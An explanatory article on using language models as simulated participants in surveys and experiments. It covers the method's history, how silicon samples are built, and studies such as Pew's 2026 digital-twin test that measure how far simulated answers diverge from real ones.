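# Language models as simulated participants in social and behavioral science

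## What is a simulated participant, and why use one?

A simulated participant is a language model that a researcher has prompted or trained to answer as a person would in a survey or experiment. The researcher describes a person to the model, gives it the question a human volunteer would see, and records the reply as if a volunteer had given it. Psychologists, economists, political scientists, pollsters and market-research companies use the method, mostly because it is cheap and fast. But the model produces its replies by predicting text, and only evidence from people can show whether people would have answered the same way.

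### How a language model produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next in a text. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the reply. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares this to rolling a die with billions of sides, on which likelier tokens take up more sides.

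The prompt is the text given to the model. For a simulated participant, it usually has three parts: a description of the person (the persona prompt), some material such as a short story, and the questionnaire. In the 1980s, Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues asked Canadians about a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 and raised the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. They asked whether this was completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. If "You are a libertarian" is put before the question, a model might give "acceptable" a probability of 0.7 (an invented figure). Each run yields one answer, so a hundred runs yield about seventy "acceptables". These are a hundred draws from a single distribution, not answers from a hundred different libertarians. A setting called the temperature changes how the draw works. At zero, the program always takes the most likely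 word, so all hundred runs should agree. Higher values make the probabilities more equal.

Developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts the next word well. The resulting base model only continues text. Given a survey question, it may continue with an answer or with another survey question, since documents contain both. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions followed well. Human raters also score its replies, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the developers adjust the language model towards replies that score highly. Post-training helps a simulation because the model now follows an instruction to answer as a libertarian, but it also makes the model's probabilities partly reflect what raters liked as well as what people write.

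### What surveys and experiments measure

A survey questions a sample of people to learn about a larger population. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 randomly selected US adults, with a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. If half the sample agrees with a statement, the share among all US adults is probably between 48.4% and 51.6%. This margin covers only the error that comes from chance in who is selected. A researcher who simulates participants with a language model can reduce random error almost to zero by running the model a million times, but this doesn't reduce any difference between the model and the population.

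To measure what difference something makes, an experimenter randomly assigns people to a treatment group, which gets the thing under study, or a control group, which does not, and compares the average outcomes. The difference is the effect size, which researchers often standardize by dividing it by the standard deviation (the typical distance of one person's answer from the average) to compare studies. Smaller effects take more people to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardized effect of size *d*, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each group, which is 400 for an effect of 0.2 and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1.

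The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. In a simple experiment it is the average outcome under treatment minus the average outcome under control, in some named population:

θ = E[Y | treatment] − E[Y | control]

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that people's answers come from one unknown process and the model's answers come from another. A researcher can apply the same formula to both, but the estimand is the human value of θ. Applying the formula to simulated answers estimates the model's θ, and no number of simulated answers can show how far that value is from the human one.

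### Where the idea came from

The first papers on simulated participants appeared within about a year of each other. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), first circulated in August 2022, introduced the Turing Experiment, in which a program must simulate a whole sample of participants in a known study, rather than pass for one arbitrary person as in the classic Turing test. A team led by Lisa Argyle called such samples "silicon samples", a term still in use.

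*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023), first released in January 2023 and revised since, brought simulated participants to economics. Economists already study an imaginary person, the perfectly rational *Homo economicus*, by giving him a budget and some preferences and working out what he would do. Horton and colleagues propose doing the same with a *Homo silicus*, but by running a language model instead of solving equations.

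Their snow-shovel experiment shows the idea's appeal. About 82% of Kahneman's respondents called the rise to $20 unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 six political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices, from $16 to $100, and collected 100 answers for each combination. Left-leaning agents judged the price rises harshly, conservative and libertarian agents were more lenient, and bigger rises generally drew worse ratings. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical, whereas 100 people would have given varied answers.

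The paper describes these effects as robust to dozens of variations of the prompt. This is mostly true, but the political pattern weakened considerably when the question was asked in ten other languages. Liberal agents rated the price rises much lower than moderate agents did in English, but slightly higher in translation.

In another of their simulations, an agent must hire one of two dishwashers, one experienced and one not, either with a $15 minimum wage (the treatment) or without one (the control). Across 43 models, the minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by about $1.31 an hour and made the agent slightly more likely to choose the experienced worker. The direction matches a field experiment that Horton had run with real employers. The pay result is close to automatic, since the agent had to hire somebody and the rule raised low wage requests. The shift towards experience is more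 informative, and it roughly tripled when the researchers added one line stating the typical wage.

Horton and colleagues consider this work closer to economic theory, a way to find ideas worth testing. They write that the results still need confirmation in humans, and do not present them as evidence about people. They also declare a financial interest in Expected Parrot, the company behind the software they recommend.

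### A correlation of 0.95

A few months later, in July 2023, *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and average human ratings, which caught psychologists' attention. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell exactly together. The researchers took 464 short moral scenarios from five earlier papers, such as yelling at a server or stealing a parking space, that people had already rated. They showed GPT-3.5 sixteen other rated scenarios as examples, then had it rate all 464. The correlation stayed above 0.93 when they looked separately at men, women and different age groups in one of the five datasets.

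The paper itself calls the finding "just one anecdote". That caution is justified because a correlation of averages across scenarios is a weak test of whether a model responds as people do.

One reason to simulate individual people is that averages hide how they differ. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) treats each person's answer to a question as the average answer plus that person's deviation from it. A program that returned the average for everybody would correlate perfectly with the averages but contain no information about how any two people differ. Most researchers still check their simulations only against averages. Of the 52 empirical papers reviewed in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, 35 tested only the averages, 11 also looked at how answers spread out, and six compared predictions with particular people's answers across several questions.

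The correlation between model and human ratings also depends on the choice of scenarios. Schröder and colleagues had a new sample of Americans rate 30 of Dillion's scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). All but one of the average ratings were more than two points from zero. A rule giving +1 to every good deed and −1 to every bad one would therefore correlate with those averages at about 0.99, and the four language models they tested did no better. The full set of 464 scenarios includes milder acts, so this rule would presumably do worse there, but a good part of any such correlation comes from distinguishing good deeds from bad ones.

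A correlation also doesn't measure how extreme the ratings are. People rated "executed a squad of surrendering enemy troops" −2.49 on average and disagreed widely. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models, rated it −4 all ten times, but its overall correlation with people's ratings was 0.99.

Schröder and colleagues then changed a few words in each scenario to alter its meaning. A man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did so "to shave him". The average human rating moved from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's moved from −3.90 to −3.82. Over all 30 scenarios, the correlation between people and models fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 to between 0.46 and 0.64. Some of that drop is statistical, since the new scenarios are odd and the average human ratings are closer to the middle of the scale, which makes a high correlation harder to achieve. All four models are also old by now, and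 a current one may well rate the shaving scenario correctly. Still, human ratings moved by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42, a difference that is hard to explain away.

### Why researchers want them anyway

The most obvious reason to use simulated participants is that they cost less than people. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* cites an exploratory study that cost $2,125 with simulated participants, against an estimated $375,000 with people. They are also faster. Horton and colleagues ran all their experiments in minutes. Savings on this scale decide whether a study happens at all when it needs 1,600 people in each group or has dozens of conditions.

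Simulated participants might also stand in for people whom researchers cannot easily question. Hullman and colleagues collect proposals to simulate political elites and small minorities, who are hard to recruit, and people of the past, who left no survey data. Other proposals they collect would give models questionnaires so long that human respondents would tire and stop paying attention. Some researchers also hope to use models in experiments that would harm real participants, such as harsher versions of the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners.

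When researchers use a simulation because people are expensive to study, they can still question a few people and see whether the simulation agrees. When the people are dead, unreachable or at risk, there is little or nothing to compare it with. Training text also often contains the least about these people. Dillion and colleagues expected language models to do best at general estimates about Western English speakers, who are among the easiest people in the world to survey.

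### Three claims of different strength

People who argue about simulated participants are often defending or attacking different claims. The most modest is that simulations can help researchers design a study. A researcher can use them to try out dozens of ideas, find questions that participants would misread, or guess how large a sample to recruit, and then run the real study on people. Igor Grossmann and his co-authors treated this as the minimum in 2023, according to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023). Even Schröder and colleagues, who advise psychologists not to use models as participants, accept them for pilot testing. The model doesn't have to be very accurate for this use because the human study will expose its false leads, but a researcher may still drop a good idea because the simulation found nothing.

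A stronger claim is that simulated answers can supplement human ones. In statistical calibration, the researcher questions a modest number of people, has the model answer for those same people and for many more, and uses the human answers to estimate and remove the model's error. Hullman and colleagues argue that, under stated assumptions, this keeps the final estimate unbiased however poor the model is. With a poor model, though, the extra answers add little precision.

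The strongest claim is that simulations can replace human participants. In an approach called heuristic validation, a researcher shows that a model matched people in some earlier cases, then trusts it in a new case without human data. Centaur's developers, who fine-tuned a model on about ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, wrote that it can simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". Hullman and colleagues argue that agreement in past cases cannot rule out a systematic error in the next one, so replacement may be adequate for exploring a hypothesis but not for confirming it. Neither of the founding papers claims that simulations can fully replace people. Dillion and colleagues mention replacement in their title but wrote that language models would probably never fully replace people.

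Many people outside universities already use simulated participants, although the debate about them continues. According to Development Corporate's *Synthetic Responses in Market Research*, 73% of market researchers in a 2025 report by the survey company Qualtrics had used synthetic responses at least once. The figure deserves some caution because Qualtrics sells such responses, and it includes people who tried them only once. Qualtrics is also investing heavily in synthetic panels, according to Forrester's *Qualtrics X4 2026 Highlights* (2026). In Britain, Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, found a research firm building simulated voters to guide canvassers in a mayoral election, and she reports that consultancies and businesses use them too. In the United States, a simulated poll by the start-up Aaru appeared on the news site Axios without being labeled as simulated. Pew Research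 Center has tried AI in place of interviews "for experimental learning only, not for reporting".

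## How is a language model turned into a sample of people?

Researchers build a silicon sample in five steps. They choose a population, write a persona prompt for each member, ask the model the survey question, read off its answer, and combine the answers, weighting each group by its share of the population. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) worked out this procedure in *Out of One, Many* using GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 is now out of date, but later researchers still follow the same steps, and their disagreements are mostly about how to carry out each one.

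### Choosing the population

The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model's training text isn't one either. Argyle and colleagues correct for this with a basic rule of probability. To find the share of a population that votes a certain way (V), take the share within each kind of background (B), multiply it by how common that background is, and add up the results:

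P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

The training text implies its own distribution of backgrounds, P(B), which is wrong for almost any population a researcher cares about. Argyle's team therefore replaced it with the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a nationally representative survey of US voters, and made one simulated participant for each respondent. The model supplied only P(V | B), the chance that someone with a given background votes a given way.

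This corrects the mix of people, but not the model's errors about each kind of person. If GPT-3 is wrong about how churchgoing Texans vote, including the right number of them won't correct that error.

### Writing the personas

Argyle and colleagues gave each simulated participant a first-person backstory. A template turned a real survey respondent's answers into short sentences about race, gender, age, state, party, ideology, church attendance, interest in politics, whether the person discussed it, and feelings about the American flag. The text ended with "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for", and GPT-3 supplied the next word. An unfinished sentence suits a base model, but a researcher can tell a post-trained model to answer as a certain person.

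Argyle and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* include some of these backstories. GPT-3 gave a 96% chance of a Trump vote for a 29-year-old white man from Louisiana who attends church and is a strong Republican, and 24% for a 23-year-old white man from Mississippi who leans Democratic and never discusses politics. The team then removed parts of the backstory to see which facts mattered. Party alone predicted votes better than ideology alone, and no single fact did as well as the full backstory. But including a few of the facts, such as the person's state, slightly reduced accuracy.

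Many different people fit the same list of ten facts. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) replaced the list with a life story of several paragraphs, written by a base model, and reported an improvement of up to 18% in matching the answers to three Pew surveys. Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Anamnesis*, turned the method into a public website with 35,000 ready-made stories. A base model wrote each story by answering questions from a real interview project. Because the narrators are fictional, a language model estimates their age and party from the stories, and the website then selects stories that fit the population the user wants.

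Yu and colleagues compared life stories with demographic lists on 20 Pew questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. They measured error by how far answers would have to move along the scale for the simulated distribution to match the human one. On biomedical and food issues, the error was 0.235 for the better of two list formats and 0.147 for the better version of the life-story method, against a human benchmark of 0.057. Across the three surveys, life stories closed between 40% and 50% of the gap between the better list and the human benchmark. The gain is real, but it was measured on one small model by the team that built the website.

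Both life-story projects use base models to write the stories because post-training reduces variety. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), which extends the stories into long interview transcripts, found that base models expressed a wider range of tone, moral judgment and political leaning. However, base models more often return invalid answers.

A researcher who already has some survey data can put it in the prompt. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) added a group's real answers to five similar questions, which made four of five models more accurate than they were with a persona alone. With only a persona, simulated Democrats had a 25% chance of saying they were "very likely" to read a given book, compared with 12% for real Democrats. The five examples greatly reduced this error. Some researchers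 go further and build digital twins or fine-tune the model on human answers.

### Putting the question

The order and labels of the answer options can change the result considerably. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for a small model, Phi-3-mini, and the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model favored whichever options came later. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models favored the option labeled "A" even when it wasn't first in the list. When the researchers averaged over every possible order, base models chose all the options about equally often, so their apparent opinions had come mostly from a preference for certain labels.

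People also respond to the order of options, so a simulation with no order effect would be unrealistic. But the models' order effects don't consistently resemble people's. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), reversing the options had a large effect in one direction for some models and a smaller effect in the opposite direction for others, so researchers can't apply one standard correction. They usually reverse the options for half of the sample instead, which cancels the bias in the average but not in any single answer.

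In a survey with several questions, the researcher must also decide whether to include the model's earlier answers in the prompt. Yu and colleagues add each answer before asking the next question, to keep each persona consistent.

### Reading off the answer

For the voting question, Argyle and colleagues used the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the next word instead of having it write an answer. They added up the probabilities for "Trump", "Donald", "Republican" and similar words, did the same for Clinton, ignored all other words, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. Another method is to draw one answer per persona, as if interviewing each person once. A researcher can also ask the model to state the whole distribution, for example "A: 25%, B: 75%".

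These methods can give very different results from the same model. Meister and colleagues, for example, told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to the words "heads" and "tails" were far from the figure in the prompt. It came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages.

They then ran the comparison on real opinions, asking five post-trained models how groups such as Democrats or women would answer. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares. If 70% of a group agree and the simulation gives 50%, the error is 0.20. GPT-4's average error was 0.229 when it stated the share for each answer, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read its word probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have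 scored 0.363. The word probabilities did worse because they put nearly all the probability on one or two options.

A model can output roughly the right percentages and still produce samples that don't match them. Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for the distribution, then drawing individual answers from it with a random-number generator. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated distributions because of Meister and colleagues' results.

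A stated distribution is a guess about a group, and people can make such guesses too. On the two datasets where Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to do the same task, the workers' average error was 0.250 and GPT-4's was 0.204. Social scientists would not accept a survey in which participants guessed what other people think, and GPT-4's guesses were only slightly more accurate than the workers'.

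The best method also depends on whether the researcher wants to match subgroups or individuals. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) produced 32 million simulated answers with eight methods and ten post-trained models, partly by rerunning Argyle's study of the 2016 vote. Asking the model to state a distribution of answers for each persona matched subgroups best. Restricting the model's output to one of the permitted options generally matched individuals best. On the 2016 votes, this raised the accuracy score by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with reading the first word's probabilities. Letting the model reason before answering did not consistently help.

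Ahnert and colleagues also varied the option list, using names or letters, in the original or reversed order. For the largest models, agreement between the versions (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.74 with restricted choice but only 0.27 with first-word probabilities. This makes first-word probabilities a poor default for post-trained models, but it doesn't invalidate Argyle's original figures, because GPT-3 was a base model completing a natural sentence.

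Temperature matters only when the model writes out an answer. In one study, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict respondents' race from their other answers. At a temperature close to zero, it predicted that every respondent was white, because that was always the most likely answer. At 1.0, the answers varied more but more of them were unusable, and the number of complete records fell from 1,781 at their usual setting of 0.7 to 1,022. Default settings on current models don't produce enough variety either. In *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), predictions from six leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation.

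### Weighting and adding up

Suppose that 60% of a district's residents live in town and 40% in the countryside, and a researcher wants to know how many support closing the main street to cars. In this invented example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 for town personas and 0.20 for countryside personas.

| What the researcher does | Town | Countryside | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|
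| Uses the real shares and the word probabilities | 0.60 × 0.70 | 0.40 × 0.20 | 50% |
| Uses the shares implied by the training text | 0.80 × 0.70 | 0.20 × 0.20 | 60% |
| Counts only the likeliest answer | 0.60 × 1 | 0.40 × 0 | 60% |
| Asks the model to state percentages | 0.60 × 0.55 | 0.40 × 0.35 | 47% |

Drawing one answer from each of 600 town personas and 400 countryside personas would again give about 50% "yes", with a typical random error of 1.4 percentage points. Counting only each persona's most likely answer gives 60%, whether the probability of "yes" in town is 0.51 or 0.70.

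If the model is right about the town but 40% of countryside residents actually support the closure, true support is 58%. The researcher who used the correct shares is then eight points off, while the two who made an obvious mistake are only two points off. A simulation can match a known total because its errors happen to cancel.

### How well did the original silicon samples work?

Because a total can be right by luck, Argyle and colleagues looked for something broader, which they named algorithmic fidelity. A model has it to the degree that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in its output mirror those in real groups. They proposed four criteria:

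- People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- People who read an answer can infer the background in the persona prompt.
- The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- Ideas, backgrounds and behavior are related to one another as they are in human data.

They set no numerical thresholds, so researchers have to judge for themselves whether a model meets them.

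In their first study, Argyle and colleagues tested whether people could recognize simulated answers. In an earlier survey, Americans had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. The researchers had GPT-3 do the same for 2,107 matching personas, then showed the lists to 2,873 people. These judges thought that a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They also guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance. GPT-3's lists therefore reflected the persona's politics, but less clearly than the real lists. Four words also give a judge very little evidence, which makes this an easy version of the Turing test.

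The second study predicted presidential votes from the ANES backstories. To compare individuals, the researchers counted any probability above 0.5 as a Republican vote. They then calculated a tetrachoric correlation, which treats each yes-or-no vote as the result of a continuous underlying preference.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Correlation, all voters | Correlation, independents |
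|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 | 0.02 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it cannot have memorized the 2020 result. The correlation was still highest that year, but the overall share was also furthest off, by six points, which is enough to make a poll useless in a close race.

The high correlations are less impressive than they look because the backstories state the person's party. GPT-3 matched 97% of strong partisans' votes, but a rule that everyone votes for their own party would presumably do very well for them too. For independents, who have no party to go by, GPT-3 matched only 53% of votes in 2020, barely better than chance. Independents are hard for anyone to predict, as Argyle and colleagues point out, because they tend to know and care least about politics, but they are also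 the voters pollsters most need new information about.

In the third study, the researchers gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to all but one of a dozen ANES questions, laid out as an interview, and had it predict the missing answer. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers was related, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1. The human and simulated values differed by 0.026 on average, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in that average, and the individual differences ranged from −0.17 to 0.24. For example, the value for interest in politics and discussing politics was 0.40 among real respondents and 0.16 in the simulation.

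The simple percentages were much worse. According to Argyle and colleagues' supplement, about 20% of the real respondents had a graduate degree, but only 0.2% of the simulated ones did. The average age was 50 in the survey and 36 in the simulation. About half of the simulated voters chose "someone else" over Trump and Clinton, compared with about a tenth of the real ones. GPT-3 made these errors even though each prompt included the respondent's real answers to the other interview questions. The simulation might still have helped researchers find relationships worth studying, but its totals were too inaccurate for polling.

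## How closely do simulated samples match real surveys?

Simulated samples match real surveys loosely, and the size of the error varies widely from question to question. In September 2026, Pew Research Center reported a test in which it put nearly 300 questions from its recent surveys to simulated versions of the people who had answered them. The human and simulated percentages differed by 12 points on average. A second human survey of the same size would usually differ from the first by only a point or two.

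### How the Pew test worked

Pew Research Center runs the American Trends Panel, a group of randomly selected US adults who take its surveys. The researchers picked three surveys from early 2026 and built a digital twin for each panelist they included (6,700 in January, 3,398 in March and 4,981 in April). Each twin's prompt gave the person's age, race, education, income, county, religious attendance and voting record. It also contained 71 items from a survey the person had taken in 2025, on subjects from trust in other people to transgender athletes. GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, then added a short "expert reflection" on what the profile implied.

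Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered each questionnaire one question at a time, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt. Each twin saw the questions and answer options in the same order as its human counterpart, and in Spanish if the person had taken the survey in Spanish. The researchers then weighted the twins as they would weight people. Because opinion can shift with events, they started the March and April simulations the day after the human surveys closed. The January simulations came several weeks late because the researchers had used that survey to test different set-ups.

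The test may be somewhat harsh on the method. The researchers acknowledge that asking a model for a whole group's percentages usually gives more accurate totals, but they simulated individuals to see which groups and questions the model got wrong. They also ran Claude at a low reasoning setting. The Center has a stake in the result because human surveys are its core work. But Claude had 71 earlier answers from every person it simulated, and few companies that sell simulated polls will have that much information.

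### What the twins got wrong

The error on a question is the average gap between the human and simulated shares of each answer. It exceeded 15 points on about 28% of the questions. The question about when abortion should be legal had a fairly typical error:

| | Legal in all cases | Legal in most | Illegal in most | Illegal in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 23% | 37% | 28% | 11% |
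| Claude Opus 4.6 twins | 13% | 49% | 37% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 twins | 16% | 32% | 49% | 4% |

Claude's four gaps average 10.5 points, and those of GPT-5.1, which the researchers also ran on the January survey, average 10. Yet 62% of Claude's twins say that abortion should be legal in all or most cases, close to the real 60%, while only 48% of GPT-5.1's do, wrongly making this a minority view. Assigning a quarter of the population to each answer would have given an average gap of 7.75 points, smaller than either model's. The average error is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulated poll would lead its reader to the right conclusion.

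Errors were larger within most groups than for the public as a whole. They averaged 12.5 points for White adults, 13.5 for Asian adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults and 15.1 for Black adults. Some of that difference could be chance, since the human figures for smaller groups are less precise. Chance can't explain the error of 16.1 points for Republicans, who are a large part of the panel. For Democrats it was 13.6. (Both figures include independents who lean towards the party.)

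Donald Trump's approval rating shows where some of the error for simulated Republicans came from. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), 37% of real adults approved of his performance in January and 34% in April. The simulation gave 46% both times, a level that surveys of real adults had last found in February 2025. Simulated Democrats were within three points of real ones, but 88% of simulated Republicans approved in both months, compared with 72% of real Republicans in January and 69% in April.

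Decades of polling on presidential approval didn't make the simulated answers more accurate, though a model's training text should contain plenty about it. Earlier polling didn't help in general either, since the average error was also 12 points on more than 120 questions that the Center had asked before.

New events caused some large errors too. The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on February 28, 2026. Among Republicans, 93% of simulated respondents approved of the US strikes, compared with 67% of real ones. Among Democrats, both figures were 9%. While 25% of Americans said they had heard a lot about data centers, only 3% of the twins did. Almost all the other twins said they had heard "a little".

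The twins' answers often bunched together. Pew Research Center found that 98% of the twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real adults. Among the adults, 24% said both benefit equally, 10% said the United States benefits more, and 19% weren't sure. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer option that no twin chose, which never happened in the human surveys.

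The twins' answers bunched together on questions about daily life as well as opinions. About 69% of the twins said they slept five or six hours a night, compared with 39% of people, and no twin said it slept four hours or less.

The twins answered factual questions correctly too often, and more biographical detail is unlikely to fix this. About half of US adults (52%) could pick out a right that the First Amendment guarantees, but 98% of the twins could. To imitate the public, a model that has learned the answer must get it wrong about half the time, and must do so when simulating the people who would get it wrong themselves. Real panelists were also about four times as likely as the twins to choose "not sure" where the survey offered it.

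Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated samples tend to exaggerate the differences between groups. For example, 97% of simulated Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 43% of real ones. But simulated samples sometimes understate differences. In the real survey, 67% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats found it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces at work, a gap of 56 points. In the simulated sample, the figures were 35% and 1%, a gap of 34 points, so shrinking the gap to correct for exaggeration would have increased the error.

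### Two models, two different publics

On the January survey, Pew Research Center measured an average error of 11.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.3 for GPT-5.1. The two models mostly did well on different questions, and neither was reliably better on any subject.

| | US adults | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
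| Their side has been losing more often than winning in politics | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale, such as "extremely" or "not at all", and Claude the middle. Among real 2024 Trump voters, 65% approved of him very strongly. GPT-5.1 put this at 88% and Claude at 46%, so his voters would look devoted in one simulated poll and lukewarm in the other. The models could also disagree about whether a group's opinion was mostly favorable. About three quarters of real Republicans viewed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, favorably. Claude put this at 85%, but 63% of GPT-5.1's simulated Republicans viewed him unfavorably.

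Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions, including Trump's approval rating, on which at least one of the models came within five points of the human survey. Claude's approval figure was nine points too high that month, so the close match must have been GPT-5.1's, even though GPT-5.1 did worse overall and badly misjudged how strongly Trump's voters approved of him. Without the human survey, researchers could not have known which model was more accurate on each question.

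### Earlier comparisons

Researchers had found similar problems in older models. In 2023, a group of political scientists used GPT-3.5 Turbo to create 30 simulated participants for each of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, the survey behind the original silicon samples. They had the simulated participants rate their feelings towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

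Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average, but this is a loose standard because individual people's ratings vary widely. The simulated averages also put the groups in roughly the right order. However, the simulated ratings varied much less than the human ones. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were also more hostile to the other side than real ones were, a difference that wasn't visible in the overall averages.

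The political scientists then ran regressions, which estimate how much a rating changes with one characteristic, such as age, when the others stay the same. Social scientists often care more about these relationships than about averages. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly between the human and simulated data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. This means that about 15% of all the coefficients were both significantly different and reversed. A reversed coefficient could show, for example, older people feeling warmer towards a group when they actually feel cooler.

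Low variation can also mislead a researcher planning a human study. The same team calculated how many partisans a survey would need for a 99% chance of detecting a change in hostility between the parties since 2012. The answer was 33 based on the simulated data and nearly ten times as many based on the human data.

Repeating the simulation didn't reliably give the same data. Political scientists ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. OpenAI updated the model between the last two runs, and in July the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest slightly cooler. Other political scientists have since found that changing the order of the facts listed about each respondent can move overall results by ten points or more.

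*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found that base models' apparent opinions came mainly from the order and labels of the answer options. These are less likely to explain the errors in Pew's test, because the twins saw the options in the same randomized orders as the panelists.

### The closest matches

Simulated samples match real surveys best on questions that pollsters ask constantly. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the strongest simulated poll they could. Their report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial reason to find fault with simulations. They had reason to expect poor results, because an earlier Verasight test, which Morris reported in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, found average errors of 4 to 23 points depending on the model.

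The new system, THESEUS, starts with 1,000 adult citizens from US Census Bureau survey data. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 of Verasight's interviews predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main news source. GPT-5.4 then reasons about this profile step by step and estimates how likely the person is to choose each answer. The researchers weight the results to match the population.

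Over 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points. The error was 2.1 points on Trump's approval and 1.8 on which party people would support in the congressional elections. Morris and colleagues found that these were close to the error they would expect from a real poll of 1,000 people. The result on Trump's approval is much better than the one from Pew's twins.

On other questions, the errors were several times larger. THESEUS was off by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela, which took place after GPT-5.4's training, and by 11 points on a choice between tax cuts and social spending. Party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in presidential approval and congressional vote. An ordinary regression on those three variables would presumably predict both well, so the language model may add little on the questions where the system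 appears most accurate. Recent human polls are also easiest to find for these questions.

Most attempts to improve THESEUS failed. Step-by-step reasoning did cut the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, but combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference, and increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse, because the model treated national figures in the news summary as instructions for every individual. The system also still needs human respondents, and the 15,000 interviews it relies on would cost $65,000 to $70,000.

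### How a good total can hide bad detail

THESEUS was much less accurate within parties than overall. Its average error was 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the overall results.

Suppose a population is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy, so total support is 50%. A simulation that puts support at 70% among Democrats and 30% among Republicans also gives a total of 50%, but it shrinks the gap between the parties from 80 points to 40. A campaign that used this simulation to decide whom to persuade would waste a lot of effort.

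A simulation can also match the totals for two questions but get the relationship between the answers wrong. Suppose that 50 people in a town of 100 trust the council, and that the same 50 trust the local newspaper. A simulation might also find 50 who trust each, but assign the two attitudes independently, so that only about 25 people trust both. Both totals would be correct, but a researcher would wrongly conclude that trust in the council is unrelated to trust in the newspaper. Researchers can catch this error only by comparing the relationship itself with human data.

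THESEUS made the opposite error from Pew's twins. It pulled both parties' answers towards an even split, whereas Claude often made Republicans nearly unanimous. One likely reason is that each of Pew's twins had to pick one option, while THESEUS recorded probabilities, which reflect the model's uncertainty about each person. THESEUS also predicted traits separately, which may have produced simulated people whose party and past vote didn't match. That would make the two parties' answers even more alike.

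### The 2026 elections

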